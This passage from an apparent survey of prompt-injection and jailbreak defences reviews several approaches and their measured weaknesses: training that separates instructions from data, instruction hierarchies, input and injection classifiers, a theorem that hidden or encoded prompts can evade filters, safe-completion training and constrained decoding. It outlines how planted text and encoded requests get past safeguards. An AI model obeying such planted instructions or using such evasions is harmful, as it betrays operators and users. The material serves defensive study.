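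Wang and colleagues found other shortcuts in a small Llama model. It treated some kinds of task as instructions wherever they appeared, and it gave special weight to whatever was nearest the start of the text. When the researchers put a few bland general sentences before the operator's main instruction, the model's success rate against one type of attack fell from 100% to below 50%. They could fix each shortcut with extra training examples, but they expected to find more. They preferred to leave a gap in the position numbers the model receives, to make the boundary between operator and user clearer. They tested their models on existing collections of attacks, so the results don't show what an attacker who studied the new numbering could do.

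### Training the model to ignore instructions in data

Chen and colleagues, at Meta and Berkeley, combine the separate message type with training. They take an ordinary task, such as writing a recipe for a named dish, and insert an unrelated request into the data. They use the model's own answer to the clean task as the good example and its answer to the inserted request as the bad one. They then train the model to make the good answer more likely relative to the bad one.

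An earlier version of the method always placed the inserted request at the end of the data. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way learned to ignore whatever came last, including the real user's request, and completed only 15.5% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools. Placing about half of the insertions at the beginning raised the completion rate to 84.5%. Attacks in AgentDojo succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7% without the defence.

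Those attacks were fixed and written without regard to this defence. Chen and colleagues also tried attacks that adapted to the model, and their method still did better overall than its predecessor. A year later, *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026), whose team included two of the researchers behind Meta-SecAlign, reported a stronger test. The team used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defence, and gave each attacker ten tries at each of 1,024 examples. The defended models were all versions of the openly available Qwen3.6-27B. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

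| Defence | Fixed attacks | Simple adapted attacks | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on whole answers | 15.0% | 2.3% | 61.2% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 0.2% | 9.0% |

Anyone who had seen only the 5.5% would have thought Meta-SecAlign a strong defence. Against the trained attacker it was barely better than nothing.

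Peng and colleagues blame the way earlier methods graded answers. An attacked model often does both things: it answers the user's question and then also obeys the seller. A single grade for the whole answer doesn't identify which part was wrong. SecOPD grades every token. The model in training writes an answer to the attacked input. An unchanged copy of the original model receives the same input without the attack, and the software calculates how likely that copy would have been to write each token of the answer. The grade for token *t* is

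*A(t) = log p(token t | clean input, original model) − log p(token t | attacked input, model in training)*

with both probabilities also taking account of the tokens already written. Training encourages tokens with a positive grade and discourages those with a negative one. Words that answer the user's question would be likely with or without the attack. Words that obey the seller are unlikely in the clean version, so they get a low grade. The defended model did as well as the original on average across seven tests of ordinary usefulness.

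This is a large improvement, but 9.0% of 1,024 is still about 92 successful attacks. For agents with tools, where an attack can do the most damage, Peng and colleagues tested only a fixed attack, and SecOPD's 4.7% was close to Meta-SecAlign's 5.5%. The team does not claim to have solved prompt injection and expects that future attacks may break its model.

### Ranking instructions by source

Some inputs can't be sorted into instructions and data. A customer's message is an instruction, but it shouldn't override the shop's. OpenAI therefore trains its models on a ranking, with the system message at the top, then the developer, the user and finally the output of tools. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it exactly. Let *B₀* be all possible answers and let *Cᵢ* be the answers that satisfy source *i*, counting down from the highest rank. Then

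*Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ* if some answer lies in both sets; otherwise *Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁*

Suppose a shop forbids its assistant to reveal other customers' addresses. If a customer asks for a reply in French, the assistant can follow both instructions, so it replies in French. If she asks for a neighbour's address, her request conflicts with the shop's rule, so the assistant follows the rule instead.

*IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats this ranking and the separation of instructions from data as related but distinct properties. Suppose the dishonest seller's product page contains an instruction to add a line praising his kettle. No higher-ranked instruction forbids that, so under a literal reading of the rule the assistant should do it. Under strict separation, the assistant would ignore the instruction because it would treat everything on the page as data.

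Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacking model that kept writing new conflicting messages, while a short program checked whether each answer obeyed the higher-ranked instruction. They then paid 127 people to attack the original and retrained models, refining their attempts as they went, with bounties that were usually $510 for each combination of model and type of task. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one. Only 0.4% of individual attempts against the retrained model worked, but the success rate per task was higher because people made about 52 attempts at each. The tasks were also of the same types the model had trained on, so the results probably overstate its resistance to attack. When the team trained an automated attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing.

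The ranking seems weaker in models without such training. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a benchmark on which open models did about half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed. It also cites a study in which claiming expertise was enough to override the ranking.

### Changing the embeddings

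*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) alters the model itself. Software labels each token as instruction or data according to where it came from. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. For data tokens, the model takes the numbers in the embedding in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). "Cancel" in the shop's instructions and "cancel" in the seller's page therefore start as different lists of numbers, and nothing the seller types can change which list his word gets.

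The researchers trained six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary tasks that included no attacks. They measured separation by placing the same stray request either among the instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it carries out the request only when it appears among the instructions. The rotation raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over models that used ordinary tags. The average success rate of injection attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one collection and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. To check that the rotation was responsible, the researchers removed it from the injected words alone, and the model obeyed them almost twice as often.

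The change helps without showing the model any attacks, but it still falls well short of a parameterised query. In a Llama model with the rotation, a simple classifier could perfectly distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens from the first layer, yet many attacks still succeeded. Pant and colleagues name ASIDE as an early example of the separation they call for, but that seems generous, because the rotation only labels tokens at the start and later layers can still mix them. The reported attacks came from fixed collections, and after what happened to Meta-SecAlign, it would be unwise to assume that the figures would hold against a trained attacker.

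### Better odds or a guarantee?

Peng and colleagues think their result challenges the view that "you cannot rely on the model to be secure". *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, June 2026) reported the opposite assessment from OWASP's Ariel Fogel, who called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". Both can be right, depending on what the operator needs to rely on the model for.

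A safety guarantee requires a boundary outside the model. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes designs in which one model plans the work from the user's request alone, while another reads untrusted text but cannot choose tools. The guarantee holds even if an injection compromises the second model, but the system can't do tasks in which the next step has to depend on the content of the untrusted text.

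Shkolnikov's system has protections both outside and inside the model. Outside it, ordinary code decides which operation to run and whether to allow an action, based only on where each input came from. He proves that untrusted text cannot change those decisions, provided the code is sound and labels the sources correctly. Inside the model, his labels and a step that strips commands out of untrusted text raised the share of attacks resisted from 27% to 94%. When attackers adapted, the share was 87%, but the proof still held.

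But the proof covers only actions. The seller in the shop could not trigger a refund, yet he might still get the assistant to tell customers that his kettle is the safest on sale. Defences currently can only make that kind of manipulation less likely, which is still useful. A lower likelihood is a poor basis for letting the assistant issue refunds, because a measured attack success rate holds only for the attacks someone has tried. The rate for Meta-SecAlign rose from 5.5% to 94.0% against different attacks, with no change to the defence.

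### When the user is the attacker

So far, the attacker has been a third party, and the user has been an innocent person whose instructions the model should follow. Chen et al. and Peng et al. both assume this and leave jailbreaks out of scope.

Even if a model never obeyed an instruction hidden in data, it could still give harmful answers. If a user asks the shop's assistant for help with a weapon, the request arrives in the user's own message, where instructions belong, so a model that answers it has still kept instructions and data apart. The harm lies in what the answer means, which neither this separation nor a parameterised query checks.

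The shop could treat customers' messages as data too. That might suit a system with one fixed job, such as sorting complaints by department, but a general assistant needs its users' instructions to know what to do.

Ranking looks more promising here, because the operator can put a safety policy in the system message, where it outranks a harmful request. Guo and colleagues tried this on a set of difficult conversations, and unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% with GPT-5-Mini to 0.7% with the retrained model. Even when the policy takes priority, someone or something still has to decide whether a given answer breaks it. A program can check whether an answer contains a secret PIN, but Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out of their training tasks because they could not write a program that would grade them objectively.

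The two attacks therefore call for checks in different places. With an injection, the important fact is who wrote the text, which the shop's software has when it fetches the product page, before the model reads it. With a jailbreak, the shop already knows who wrote the message, so it has to judge either the user's request or, afterward, the model's response.

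## What can a check on the prompt catch, and what must it miss?

The usual tool for judging a request is an input classifier, a small language model that developers have trained on prompts marked as harmful or harmless. The system blocks any prompt whose score reaches the threshold. A general-purpose model can do the same job without special training. The operator's software asks it whether the prompt is harmful and compares how likely its first word is to be "yes" or "no":

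*s = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))*

Wang and colleagues describe some earlier filters that measured only how unlikely a prompt's wording was, according to a language model. These could catch attacks that add strings of gibberish, but not attacks in fluent English. Some recent filters use a language model to infer what the user wants before judging the prompt, which takes more computation.

Checking the prompt takes little compute and, if the model waits for the result, happens before any side effect. The operator can also respond quickly to a new attack. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains that a company can filter out a newly discovered kind of prompt without retraining its model. The same kind of classifier can screen the documents an assistant fetches.

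A prompt filter is limited because it must predict how the model will answer. The model may give a false reply to a harmless question about returns, or respond safely to a harmful prompt. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a set of prompts to four models, two of them altered to suppress refusals. They found that 57% of the prompts were unsafe, but only 45% of the final answers were.

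A filter that scores one message at a time also misses harmful aims that only the sequence of messages reveals. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes conversations of this kind, in which each message looks innocent.

### When harmful prompts are rare

The shop's filter was wrong about most of the messages it flagged, although its false positive rate was only 1%. Catching more of the harmful messages would barely raise the share of flags that are right. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 950 harmful prompts and 9,990 harmless ones, so under 9% of its 10,940 flags are right. If it caught all 1,000 harmful prompts, that share would rise only to 9.1%.

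If *h* is the harmful share of all prompts, *c* the share of harmful prompts that the filter catches, and *f* its false positive rate, then

*share of flags that are right = h × c / (h × c + (1 − h) × f)*

In a test where half the prompts are harmful, 99% of this filter's flags would be correct. In the service's real traffic, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095%, or roughly one in 1,050 harmless prompts, for even half of its flags to be correct.

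How much this matters depends on what the operator does with a flag. If each flag closes an account, more than nine in ten of the people who lose their accounts have done nothing wrong. If a flag only sends the prompt to a slower, more careful check, the operator has to run that check on about 11,000 prompts instead of a million, which is useful even though most of the 11,000 are harmless.

Current filters don't reach the 1% in this example on hard tests. Wu and colleagues tested 18 of them on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts. PolyGuard-8B, which best balanced the two kinds of error, missed 9.58% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of the harmless ones. At those rates, it would stop about 904 of the 1,000 harmful prompts in the example, along with about 91,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the prompts it stopped would be harmful.

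That calculation is a little unfair to PolyGuard because many of the harmful prompts were disguised attacks, which are harder to catch than everyday misuse. But Wu and colleagues took the safe prompts from real conversations, so the test's difficulty is less likely to explain the false positives. Among the other filters, Google's ShieldGemma models and Meta's Llama Guard 2 mostly erred by blocking harmless text, while Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard mostly erred by passing harmful text. Three larger language models set most of the reference labels by majority vote, so some apparent errors may be disagreements about what counts as harmful.

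Four of the filters also label the kind of harm they find. The best scored 62% on F1, a measure that combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of cases it finds. So if the shop told the woman with the exploded kettle which rule she had broken, it might well name the wrong one.

### Blocked phrases and permitted topics

The simplest input filter is a list of known bad phrases. It is fast, and anyone can see why it blocked a message. As Wang and colleagues note, it misses new attacks that match nothing on the list. It also can't distinguish a customer whose kettle exploded from someone who wants help with explosives if both use a listed word. The web application firewalls that OWASP calls unreliable work in much the same way.

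A narrow application can list what it allows instead of what it blocks. A shop's assistant can accept the dozen or so topics it handles, such as orders, deliveries and returns, and refuse everything else. The filter then blocks a request for help with a weapon because it is off topic, without having to recognise it as dangerous. Being new doesn't help an attack get past the filter unless the attack also looks like shopping. This approach is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

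Deciding whether a message fits a permitted topic usually requires another classifier, with its own threshold and errors. A question about a cleaning product can be on topic and still be dangerous. The dishonest seller's planted text is also on topic, since it is part of a product page. For a general-purpose assistant, the list of permitted topics would have to be so broad that it would exclude very little.

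### Screening what the assistant fetches

Small classifiers that look for planted instructions are popular with agent builders because they require no change to the model. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen of them on the text that tools return to an agent. He used AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Both come with the correct tool calls for each task, so Liu could run the calls without a language model and collect outputs he knew were harmless. He then planted attacks, reran the calls, and counted an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. He also used BIPIA, an older collection of attacks hidden in emails, tables and code.

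The table shows five of the detectors. The first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold. For the last three columns, Liu set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless text in that test.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
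| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to one of the harmless outputs, a message confirming that a password had been updated. An agent that discards flagged outputs would fail a task in which nothing was wrong.

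False positives also add up over a task. If a detector flags a share *f* of harmless outputs, and a task needs *k* of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is

*1 − (1 − f)^k*

provided that the errors are independent. AgentDojo's tasks averaged about 3.5 outputs, so a rate of 30.1% should stop about 71% of tasks, close to the 69.1% that Liu measured for ProtectAI v2.

PIGuard did best on BIPIA, but Liu found 1,116 examples built from BIPIA in its published training data. The data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks that he had planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts, not inside the records that a tool returns. Training on those attacks hardly helped PIGuard, which caught 52.1% of the outputs that carried one of them and 55.8% of the outputs that carried an attack it hadn't trained on. As far as Liu could find, Horizon-Labs hadn't trained on attacks from any of the tests, but its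 developers had trained it on tool outputs with instructions planted in them. The format of the training examples seems to matter more than the wording of the attacks.

Prompt checks also wrongly flag harmless text about computers. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a set of defences flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved passages, mostly because technical documentation and similar material contain language that resembles instructions. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), two detectors trained specifically on injections flagged 38% and 47% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless texts. Two more general safety filters flagged 15% and 18% but caught far fewer attacks. Raising the threshold couldn't fix the specialised detectors, because about a third of the texts they wrongly flagged had scores above 0.9.

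*PIDS-Bench* attributes this over-blocking to training on injections. Liu's results suggest that specialised detectors don't have to over-block, since Horizon-Labs is one and flagged almost nothing harmless in either agent test. But he didn't test it on the same kind of difficult text, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other.

Even the good figures in the table probably overstate how well the detectors would work in real use. Liu set each detector's threshold on the same data used to test it, and nobody adapted the attacks to the detector. Most detectors also missed most attacks in which the planted text asked for a harmless but unrelated task. Only PIGuard caught more than 39% of them.

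The same weakness appears in live use. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a filter that the security company Sangfor ran in production from April to June 2026. Its developers had trained it on about 200,000 records. From the threats that got past it, they selected six kinds to study. Three had an unfamiliar form, such as a request rewritten in classical Chinese, and three had an unfamiliar subject, such as help with gambling. The developers could train later versions on each kind only after they had found it.

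### A limit that more training cannot remove

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, asked whether a good enough filter could eventually catch everything. They proved that, under certain conditions, it could not. They revised the work for a conference as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026). Their theorem on prompts has four conditions:

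1. The filter runs much faster than the model it protects.
2. The filter's developers can send prompts to the model and study its answers, but the filter doesn't use the model's weights or internal states. This is called black-box access.
3. The filter has to accept ordinary prompts, and there are a great many different ordinary prompts.
4. Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a set number of steps to solve. The steps have to happen one after another, so extra processors don't help.

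Under these conditions, for any source of ordinary prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts such that the harmful prompts work on the model and the filter can't tell them apart from the ordinary ones.

The filter misses these harmful prompts because, unlike the model, it doesn't have enough time to work out what they conceal. It can't even detect that something is concealed, because the prompts look like ones an ordinary user might type. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because the filter's scores for these prompts have almost the same distribution as its scores for ordinary ones. If the operator lowers the threshold until the filter catches 95% of the harmful prompts, it will also block about 95% of the ordinary ones.

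The fourth condition is an assumption. The original time-lock puzzle, from 1996, depends on the conjecture that nobody can find a shortcut for a long chain of squarings without knowing a secret number. Cryptographers have since built such puzzles on other assumptions, including one that may hold even against quantum computers.

*Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture that Gluch gave at MIT, also gives "much faster" a particular meaning. If the model takes about *t* steps to produce a token, the theorem rules out filters that take far fewer than *t^ε* steps in sequence, for some number *ε* between 0 and 1. If *ε* were one half and the model took a million steps, the theorem would apply only to filters that take well under a thousand. The theorem doesn't give a value of *ε* for real systems. Ball and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters,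 is much smaller than the leading models, but that alone doesn't show the gap is large enough for the theorem to apply.

The 2025 version also has two results for stronger filters. A filter can run longer than the model and still fail if the model and the attacker share a secret key, or if the model publishes a key that the attacker can use. These results require more standard cryptography, with functions that are hard to reverse for the shared key and public-key encryption for the published one. But both require the model to cooperate with the attacker, which would normally mean that someone had built it to do so.

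Ball and colleagues also considered filters that rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it. Their argument uses watermarks, which are hidden marks that survive some kinds of editing. If a watermark can survive every edit the filter is allowed to make, a harmful request can survive the filter too.

### The separate theorem on answers

Ball and colleagues also have a theorem about checking the answer, but its conditions are quite different. The filter reads the prompt and the answer together and may run for longer than the model. In their construction, however, recognising whether an answer is harmful takes far more computation than either the model or the filter can do. Under the time-lock assumption, there is then a model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones.

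One example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. The harm might become clear only after the company has followed the plan.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore has little bearing on an answer that openly gives instructions for a weapon. The limit still applies to prompt filters when a request would be clearly harmful in plain English, because the attacker can disguise it. Whether it applies to output filters depends largely on whether the harm is visible in the text that the user finally receives.

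### Is the model in the proof too strange?

Ball and colleagues consider an outside body that has to filter models without inspecting them. Such a filter would have to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough, even a contrived one. The model in their proof looks for a hidden puzzle in every prompt, solves the puzzle if there is one, and obeys whatever it finds. The most obvious objection is that nobody would build such a model, and Ball and colleagues agree that it may seem contrived.

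They also reply that cryptographers have often seen artificial weaknesses become real ones. In 2016, for example, thieves took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum network by exploiting a flaw that had seemed contrived. They add that real models have shown strange hidden behaviour, such as complying with their training only in some circumstances. This second reply seems weaker, since a model can behave differently during training without solving puzzles in its prompts.

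Ball and colleagues sent 1,097 known jailbreak prompts to two small filters. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of them, and ShieldGemma let through 79%. When the researchers encoded the prompts in five simple ways, Llama Guard 2 let through between 66% and 88%, depending on the encoding, and ShieldGemma let through between 78% and 92%. Encoding made less difference to ShieldGemma because it already missed most of the unencoded prompts. Wu and colleagues tested ten kinds of attack and found that encoded requests reduced the filters' accuracy most.

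The 79% is puzzling because in Wu and colleagues' test, ShieldGemma mostly made the opposite mistake and blocked harmless text. Different thresholds or instructions could explain this. Whatever the cause, an operator shouldn't expect a filter to keep its published error rate in a different set-up.

Inspired by the theorem, Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues used simple codes to get forbidden answers from several commercial models, including Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Quanta Magazine attributes this to filters too weak to decode the requests, while Ball and colleagues describe it as a failure of the safety training inside the models. Outside testers of a commercial service often can't tell which control failed, so the result shows that encoded requests can work but is less clear evidence about input filters.

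The simple codes in these attacks look odd, so a shop's assistant could block them by refusing any message that isn't readable text about shopping. A general assistant with a similar rule would refuse more legitimate requests, because programmers have good reasons to paste in encoded text. The rule wouldn't stop the theorem's prompts in either case, because they look ordinary.

Another objection is that the theorem concerns the worst case, as Marinov and Fitzgerald make clear. It shows that someone could build a malicious version of an honest model, but it does not establish that anyone can jailbreak a particular model that a company has trained honestly. Quanta Magazine's claim that there will "always" be a way through is therefore stronger than the proof. But attackers look for the worst case, and Ball and colleagues reply that the result should still warn operators against overconfidence,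 particularly when skilled people design prompts to cause harm.

Some would answer that a filter only has to reduce the number of harmful requests that succeed. This seems right, and the theorem doesn't contradict it, because Ball and colleagues were asking whether filters can guarantee safety. In their experiment, Llama Guard 2 stopped about two thirds of the jailbreaks that they hadn't encoded, which would be useful in a real service. But an operator couldn't tell from that result how many future attacks the filter would stop.

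Ball and colleagues conclude that developers should devote at least as much computation to safety as to capability. Their proof gives a reason not to rely on a filter that uses very little computation, but it doesn't show that one as powerful as the model would work. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that such a filter might have weaknesses of its own. It is also unclear why an operator who trusts a filter as capable as the model wouldn't use the filter to answer the questions.

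### Does harm fall to zero with more effort?

In 2026, Dutt and colleagues studied a different kind of limited filter, which can draw up to *q* candidate answers from the model and must choose one of them. They assume that safety training makes harmful answers less likely but never reduces their probability to zero. Under that assumption, some chance of a harmful answer remains for any fixed *q*.

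If each of the *q* candidates for one prompt is independently harmful with probability *p*, then all of them are harmful with probability *p^q*. When all of them are harmful, even a perfect judge has nothing safe to choose.

Dutt and colleagues then measured the harmful share on difficult prompts. For a small Llama model, the share fell from 42% with one candidate to 28% with 16, and then only to 26% with 64. For a Nemotron model with 120 billion parameters, it fell from 24% to 12% and then to 9%. They call the level where the share settles a "harm floor".

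Their proposition doesn't explain this floor, because the chance it guarantees can shrink as *q* grows. If every prompt had a 42% chance of a harmful answer, 16 independent candidates would all be harmful about once in a million times. The measured 28% must have some other cause, perhaps that some prompts nearly always produce harmful answers or that the filter often chooses badly. The filter ranked answers largely by keywords, and the researchers also used keywords, without human judges, to decide which answers were harmful. Dutt and colleagues caution that the floors are evidence of remaining risk in these tests, not firm lower limits for every system.

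The requirement to choose an answer also matters, because a filter that could reject all the candidates and send a fixed refusal would not have to pass anything harmful. It could bring the rate of harmful answers to zero by refusing every request, so the main question is how many harmless requests it would refuse.

### Reading the model instead of the prompt

The theorem on prompts assumes black-box access, so it doesn't cover a check that reads the model's internal states, such as an activation probe. In the proof, the filter fails because, unlike the model, it doesn't have time to work out the hidden request. The model must work out the request before it can follow it, so traces of the result should be in its internal states, where a check could look for them without repeating the work. Ball and colleagues conclude from this that a government body that audits models should have access to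 their weights.

That removes the obstacle in the proof, but it doesn't guarantee such a check will succeed. Someone still has to find which patterns among the model's numbers indicate a harmful request, and an attacker may be able to avoid them.

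## What can be constrained while the model generates?

An activation probe reads the model's internal states without changing the answer. Developers and operators can also limit what the model generates, and in most commercial models the developer does this through training.

### Refusals and safe completions

In refusal training, the developer rewards the model for answering requests that a policy allows and declining those it forbids. The model then acts as its own prompt filter and has a similar weakness, because it has to decide whether to help from the request alone. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how much can depend on wording. OpenAI's o3, which was trained this way, received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise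 but refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI propose judging the answer instead, an approach they call safe-completion training. In the first of its two stages, they show a model the policy for the relevant kind of request, collect its reasoning and answer, and then train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer without seeing the policy. The training examples include direct answers, general answers that leave out operational detail, and refusals that give a reason and suggest something safer.

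The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which each answer earns

*reward = h × s*

where *h* is a score for helpfulness and *s* a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose (the scores are invented) that someone asks about a dangerous chemical reaction. Full instructions might score *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains the hazard and how professionals control it might score *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore favours the third answer, whereas refusal training could have given the bare refusal full marks.

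OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to match. The old test was whether the user was seeking instructions, and the new test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. Intent still matters, since the model should refuse a user who announces a plan to blow up a building, even if the information is general enough that it would otherwise be allowed.

All this evaluation happens during training. Once the model is deployed, nothing checks the finished answer unless the operator adds an output filter, and the model can still misjudge what it is writing.

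Yuan and colleagues built two models that differed only in their safety training, to isolate its effect. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained for safe completion but differed from o3 in many other ways. Outside reviewers who were not shown OpenAI's policy rated answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than its pair |
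|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3, refusals | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, safe completions | 90% | 56% |

The gain in helpfulness is much clearer than the gain in safety, and Yuan and colleagues describe the matched pair as equally safe. But the unsafe answers became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automatic grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The matched pair shifted in the same direction on a larger set of about 9,000 prompts, so GPT-5's greater general ability probably doesn't fully explain the difference. This is a real improvement on the first test of graceful failure, which is how much harm gets through when a control fails. However, the evidence comes from ordinary traffic, and a determined attacker could keep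 asking until the model supplied the missing details.

### Is a general answer a safe answer?

Safe completion relies partly on the idea that a general answer does less harm than a detailed one. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 20 models in *OpenSafeIntent*. They wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous one.

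A grader judged 58.14% of answers unsafe when models answered ambiguous requests in general terms, and 52.06% when they answered directly. The share fell to 18.65% when the model first turned the request into a safer task and then answered that task concretely. A general answer that omits the steps can still reveal the weak points or the mechanism that a malicious user needs.

Models probably give general answers mainly to riskier requests, so the figures don't show that general answers are more dangerous than direct ones. The good figure for reframed answers may also partly reflect the requests, since some are easier to turn into something safe.

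Small changes in wording also mattered. Models answered all five wordings of an ambiguous request safely in only 53.24% of sets. In 25.37%, some wordings got a safe answer and others an unsafe one, so a jailbreaker could often have succeeded by rephrasing the request. Uppaal and colleagues also showed each model the prompts on which it had failed and asked what kind of answer would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal, although it had first given unsafe detail. In those cases, the model could classify the request correctly but didn't act on the classification while writing.

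The grader in this test was a language model. On ambiguous prompts, its harm scores, on a scale from 0 to 3, differed from people's by an average of 0.78 points, while people differed from one another by 0.56. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the large gap between reframed answers and the rest.

Safe completions seem even harder to produce when the input includes images. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of models that read both pictures and text, the GPT-5 family had the highest average rate of safe completions, at only 7.9%.

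OpenAI has continued with the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September 2026, did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every safety evaluation, while refusing fewer harmless requests. OpenAI ran these evaluations without the classifiers and other safeguards used in deployment, so they measure the effect of the training itself. OpenAI also tested Astra against adaptive attackers that could read its answers and adjust over several turns, counting a model as successful at a budget of *n* attacks only if it resisted all *n*. Astra did better than earlier models, even though the attackers were quite different from those used in its training, which suggests that it learned to resist more than the attacks it was trained on.

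### How trained behaviour fails

Refusals and safe completions don't depend on a separate component that could crash or time out, so an operator doesn't have to choose between failing open and failing closed. The operator also can't skip them to save time when the service is busy. Training models to rank instructions by source has the same advantages.

The disadvantage of relying on the model to refuse harmful requests is that a failure leaves little trace. A classifier records a score even when the score is wrong, but when a user persuades the model to give a harmful answer, the log entry looks much like any other. The operator may learn of the failure only if someone else reads the answer.

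Repair can be slow as well, because it usually means retraining the model, which may change other behaviour. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training refusals in three open models. No method managed to avoid concentrating refusal in a few fragile parts of the model, preserve its general ability, and let developers correct its behaviour with small, targeted edits all at once.

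Developers can prepare some adjustments in advance. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can apply a more conservative refusal boundary to users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Another approach steers the model's internal states while it runs. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes an earlier system that pushes these states toward safe content, and proposes a method for keeping refusals while adding explanations and constructive alternatives.

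### Restricting the next token

Training changes how likely a harmful answer is. Constrained decoding can make some answers impossible. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to everything in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero. It then rescales the rest so that they add up to one. If *A* is the set of permitted tokens and *p(v)* is the model's probability for token *v*, the new probability is

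*q(v) = p(v) / (sum of p(w) over all w in A)* if *v* is in *A*; otherwise *q(v) = 0*

Suppose the shop's software sorts complaints under three labels, *refund*, *repair* and *delivery*, each one token long. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, the total is 0.20. Dividing each probability by 0.20 gives 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25.

For longer outputs, the software follows a grammar, a formal description of every permitted output, and computes a new set *A* after each token. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that any output that finishes under such a mask fits the grammar. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that the output might still never finish, or might be wrong. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes form from content. For example, a mask can rule out a malformed database command, but a well-formed command may still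 delete the wrong record.

The complaint in the example may have nothing to do with refunds. Before the rescaling, the model had placed 80% of its probability on tokens outside the list, perhaps because none of the labels fitted. After the rescaling, *refund* has 50%, and the output no longer shows how much probability lay outside the list. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) uses the total probability of the permitted tokens to measure how strongly a constraint distorts the model's choices. In its small example, which forces an answer into a fixed data format, the total stayed below 0.53 throughout and was close to zero for the early tokens. The shop could log this total and send complaints with a low total to a person. It could also add a label for "none of these".

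A mask can even steer the model toward a bad choice, because it works one token at a time. Suppose the shop lets its assistant output only "refund approved" or "needs review", so that no machine ever denies a refund. For one customer, the model gives "refund" a probability of 0.6 and "needs" 0.4. After "refund", it gives "denied" 0.9 and "approved" 0.1. After "needs", it gives "review" 0.9. The mask cannot take the second word into account when the software picks the first, so it produces

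- "refund approved" with probability 0.6
- "needs review" with probability 0.4

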